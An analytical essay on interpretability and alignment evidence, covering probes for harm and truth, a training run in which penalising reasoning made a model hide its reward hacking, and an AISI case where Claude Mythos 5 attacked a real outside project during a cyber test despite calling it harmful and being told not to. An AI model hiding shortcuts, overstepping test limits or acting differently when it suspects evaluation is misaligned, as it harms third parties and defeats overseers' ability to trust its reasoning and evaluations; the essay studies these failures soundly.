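The first result is the stronger evidence, because a general push towards refusing wouldn't make a model say "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret because a refusal can start with "No", so steering towards refusal could have produced that answer however the model interpreted the instruction. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked what would happen without the request to answer "Certainly" or "No". The reply was that the results would be mixed, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining to answer.

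Steering shows that a direction influences a model's answers, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity of the labels. If the direction stood for "people would call this harmful", steering along it should also make the model answer "Certainly" when asked whether an instruction could cause harm. The experiment clearly separates harmfulness from refusal, but it doesn't separate harm from perceived harm, because people labelled the instructions.

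Testing whether a probe tracks harm or the average rater's opinion of harm would require harms that ordinary raters miss. Researchers could collect medical answers containing dosage errors that most readers would overlook but a pharmacist would catch, along with safe answers that most readers find alarming. If a probe trained on ordinary examples classified the answers with dosage errors as harmful, that would be evidence that its direction tracks something closer to harm than to the average rater's opinion. The model would need to know enough medicine to recognise the errors, or the test would measure its medical knowledge instead.

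Directions for emotions raise a similar question. Rhee counts emotion-related directions as indirect evidence that the patterns people leave in text can become stable and causally active inside a model. If steering along a fear-related direction made a model write more fearfully, we would know that the direction affects its writing, but not whether it represents fear or the way frightened people write, because steering would change the text in either case.

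### Truth and common belief

Probes for truth have the same problem as probes for harm. Someone might train one on simple statements labeled true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". But these labels also match what nearly everyone believes, so the probe could score perfectly by tracking common belief.

Popular mistakes and unpopular truths can distinguish between the two.

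| Statement | True | Widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | no | yes |
| Lightning can strike the same place twice | yes | no |

A probe that classifies the third statement as true and the fourth as false is tracking common belief, or at least the frequency of old sayings, while a probe that classifies both correctly is tracking something else.

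That something else might still be expert belief. The researcher who labels the statement about brains relies on what scientists think, and no one can label a statement whose truth is unknown, so a probe that tracked expert belief would pass every test that people can check. This is close to the choice between the two reporters in the vault example.

Researchers could partly get around this by training a probe on statements whose truth experts knew at one time, then testing it on questions that experts settled later. The model would have to predate the answers, since a newer one could have been trained on them. Success would show only that the probe had predicted later expert opinion, but this is much better evidence of tracking the truth than agreement with what experts already believed.

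### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers also teach models values through rewards and penalties during training, and these, like labels, can fit several interpretations. Models often find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, known as reward hacking. For example, a model may write code that passes a set of tests but doesn't solve the general problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

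The model could have learned to avoid shortcuts or to avoid writing about them. The table shows when each kind of penalty would apply.

| What the model does | Penalty for taking shortcuts | Penalty for writing about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | yes | yes |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | yes | no |
| Considers a shortcut and rejects it | no | yes |
| Solves the task without considering a shortcut | no | no |

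The developers wanted the first kind of penalty, but they got the second kind to the extent that the penalty depended on the written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model of that name, gives figures from the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

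Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts on a set of tasks at the start and didn't mention 112 of them. If shortcuts became 26 per cent more common, it would take 1,260 on the same tasks by the end and leave about 459 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. This calculation is rough, because Google measured signs of shortcuts and couldn't count every shortcut directly, but it suggests that someone who looked only at the fall of 61 per cent would have been misled.

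The penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. Google's report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the model's written reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. The increase in shortcut use could have another cause, because models often find more shortcuts as training continues.

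Models can also learn not to mention their shortcuts even when mentioning them isn't penalised. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models were trained with a standard penalty for drifting too far from their earlier outputs. The models learned to take shortcuts but wrote as if they were solving the problem. This may be because a model that changed its solutions but kept its old style of reasoning drifted less than one that changed both, and so was penalised less.

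Neither result shows that a model lost its concept of cheating, since it might still distinguish shortcuts from proper solutions internally after it stops writing about the difference. A probe could test this by comparing the model's internal activity when it mentions a shortcut it takes and when it doesn't. The Google run is still a problem for developers who judge a model's honesty by its written reasoning, because the penalty made the reasoning look better while the model's conduct got worse.

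### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test. The model tried to attack a software project run by people who had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

The model had described its targets as simulated characters, so it might have understood that attacking a real person is harmful but wrongly believed that its targets weren't real. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation where nothing the model did could reach the internet. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the main target was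 a real, unrelated person. They then either let it continue the task or asked it directly about the target and the limits of the test.

With about four additions, the model said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. In a further test, the summary included an added instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

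Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depended partly on the question. When asked only whether the target was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined what the models wrote while attacking. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other attacks, the model wrote nothing about such harm.

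When asked whether the target was real, Mythos 5 gave clearly invalid reasons more often than any other model. For example, it inferred that the target was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid reasons the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction, so Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it continue. They have only indirect evidence about why training would produce such reasoning.

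### A wrong concept, or one that doesn't govern action

When a model does harm, developers need to know whether it has the wrong concept of harm or has the right one but doesn't act on it, because better labels would help only in the first case. Similarly, explaining the word "harmful" wouldn't help a smoker who already knows that cigarettes are harmful.

The attack could have several explanations, which predict different combinations of answers and internal activity.

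| Explanation | Answer when someone asks about the attack | Activity linked to harm during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The model's concept of harm doesn't cover such attacks | Harmless | Low |
| The model wrongly believes the target is simulated | Harmless | Low |
| The model has the right concept but doesn't apply it during the task | Harmful | Low |
| The model applies the concept but something else outweighs it | Harmful | High |

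Once the researchers had added enough evidence, the model answered "harmful", which counts against the first two explanations. It doesn't completely rule out the second, since the model might judge the target differently when asked than in the middle of a task. The written reasoning suggests that both of the last two explanations may be right in different runs, but a model can register harm without writing about it. Reading a harmfulness probe during the attack would give better evidence.

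Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. If so, more examples of harmful and harmless answers would probably improve what the model says about attacks but change little of what it does. Training on long tasks in which finishing the job conflicts with avoiding harm seems more likely to help.

The jailbreaks Zhao and colleagues studied are a simpler case of the same kind. In some of them, the activity linked to harmfulness stayed high, but the model complied because the activity linked to refusal had fallen. This shows roughly where the connection between the concept and the action failed.

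Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why finding a concept in a system doesn't show how the system is using it. If a system's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It could also represent that people will die as something it believes, aims at or is only supposing for the sake of argument. Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a log of what a system believes, wants and intends from moment to moment. Current probes for harmfulness are far from this, since they can show that a model registers harm but not whether it treats the harm as a reason to stop.

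Good conduct doesn't show that a model has the right concept, either. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that could tempt them to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent. But the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise that someone was testing their alignment, so they may have been avoiding either harm or what they expected evaluators to object to. Telling these explanations apart requires cases that the model doesn't take for a test, and those are becoming harder to construct.

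When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 didn't complete an attack, they mostly wrote that it would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. Someone who counted only completed attacks would treat both kinds of restraint as equally safe, but restraint based on practical obstacles could disappear as soon as an attack became easier.
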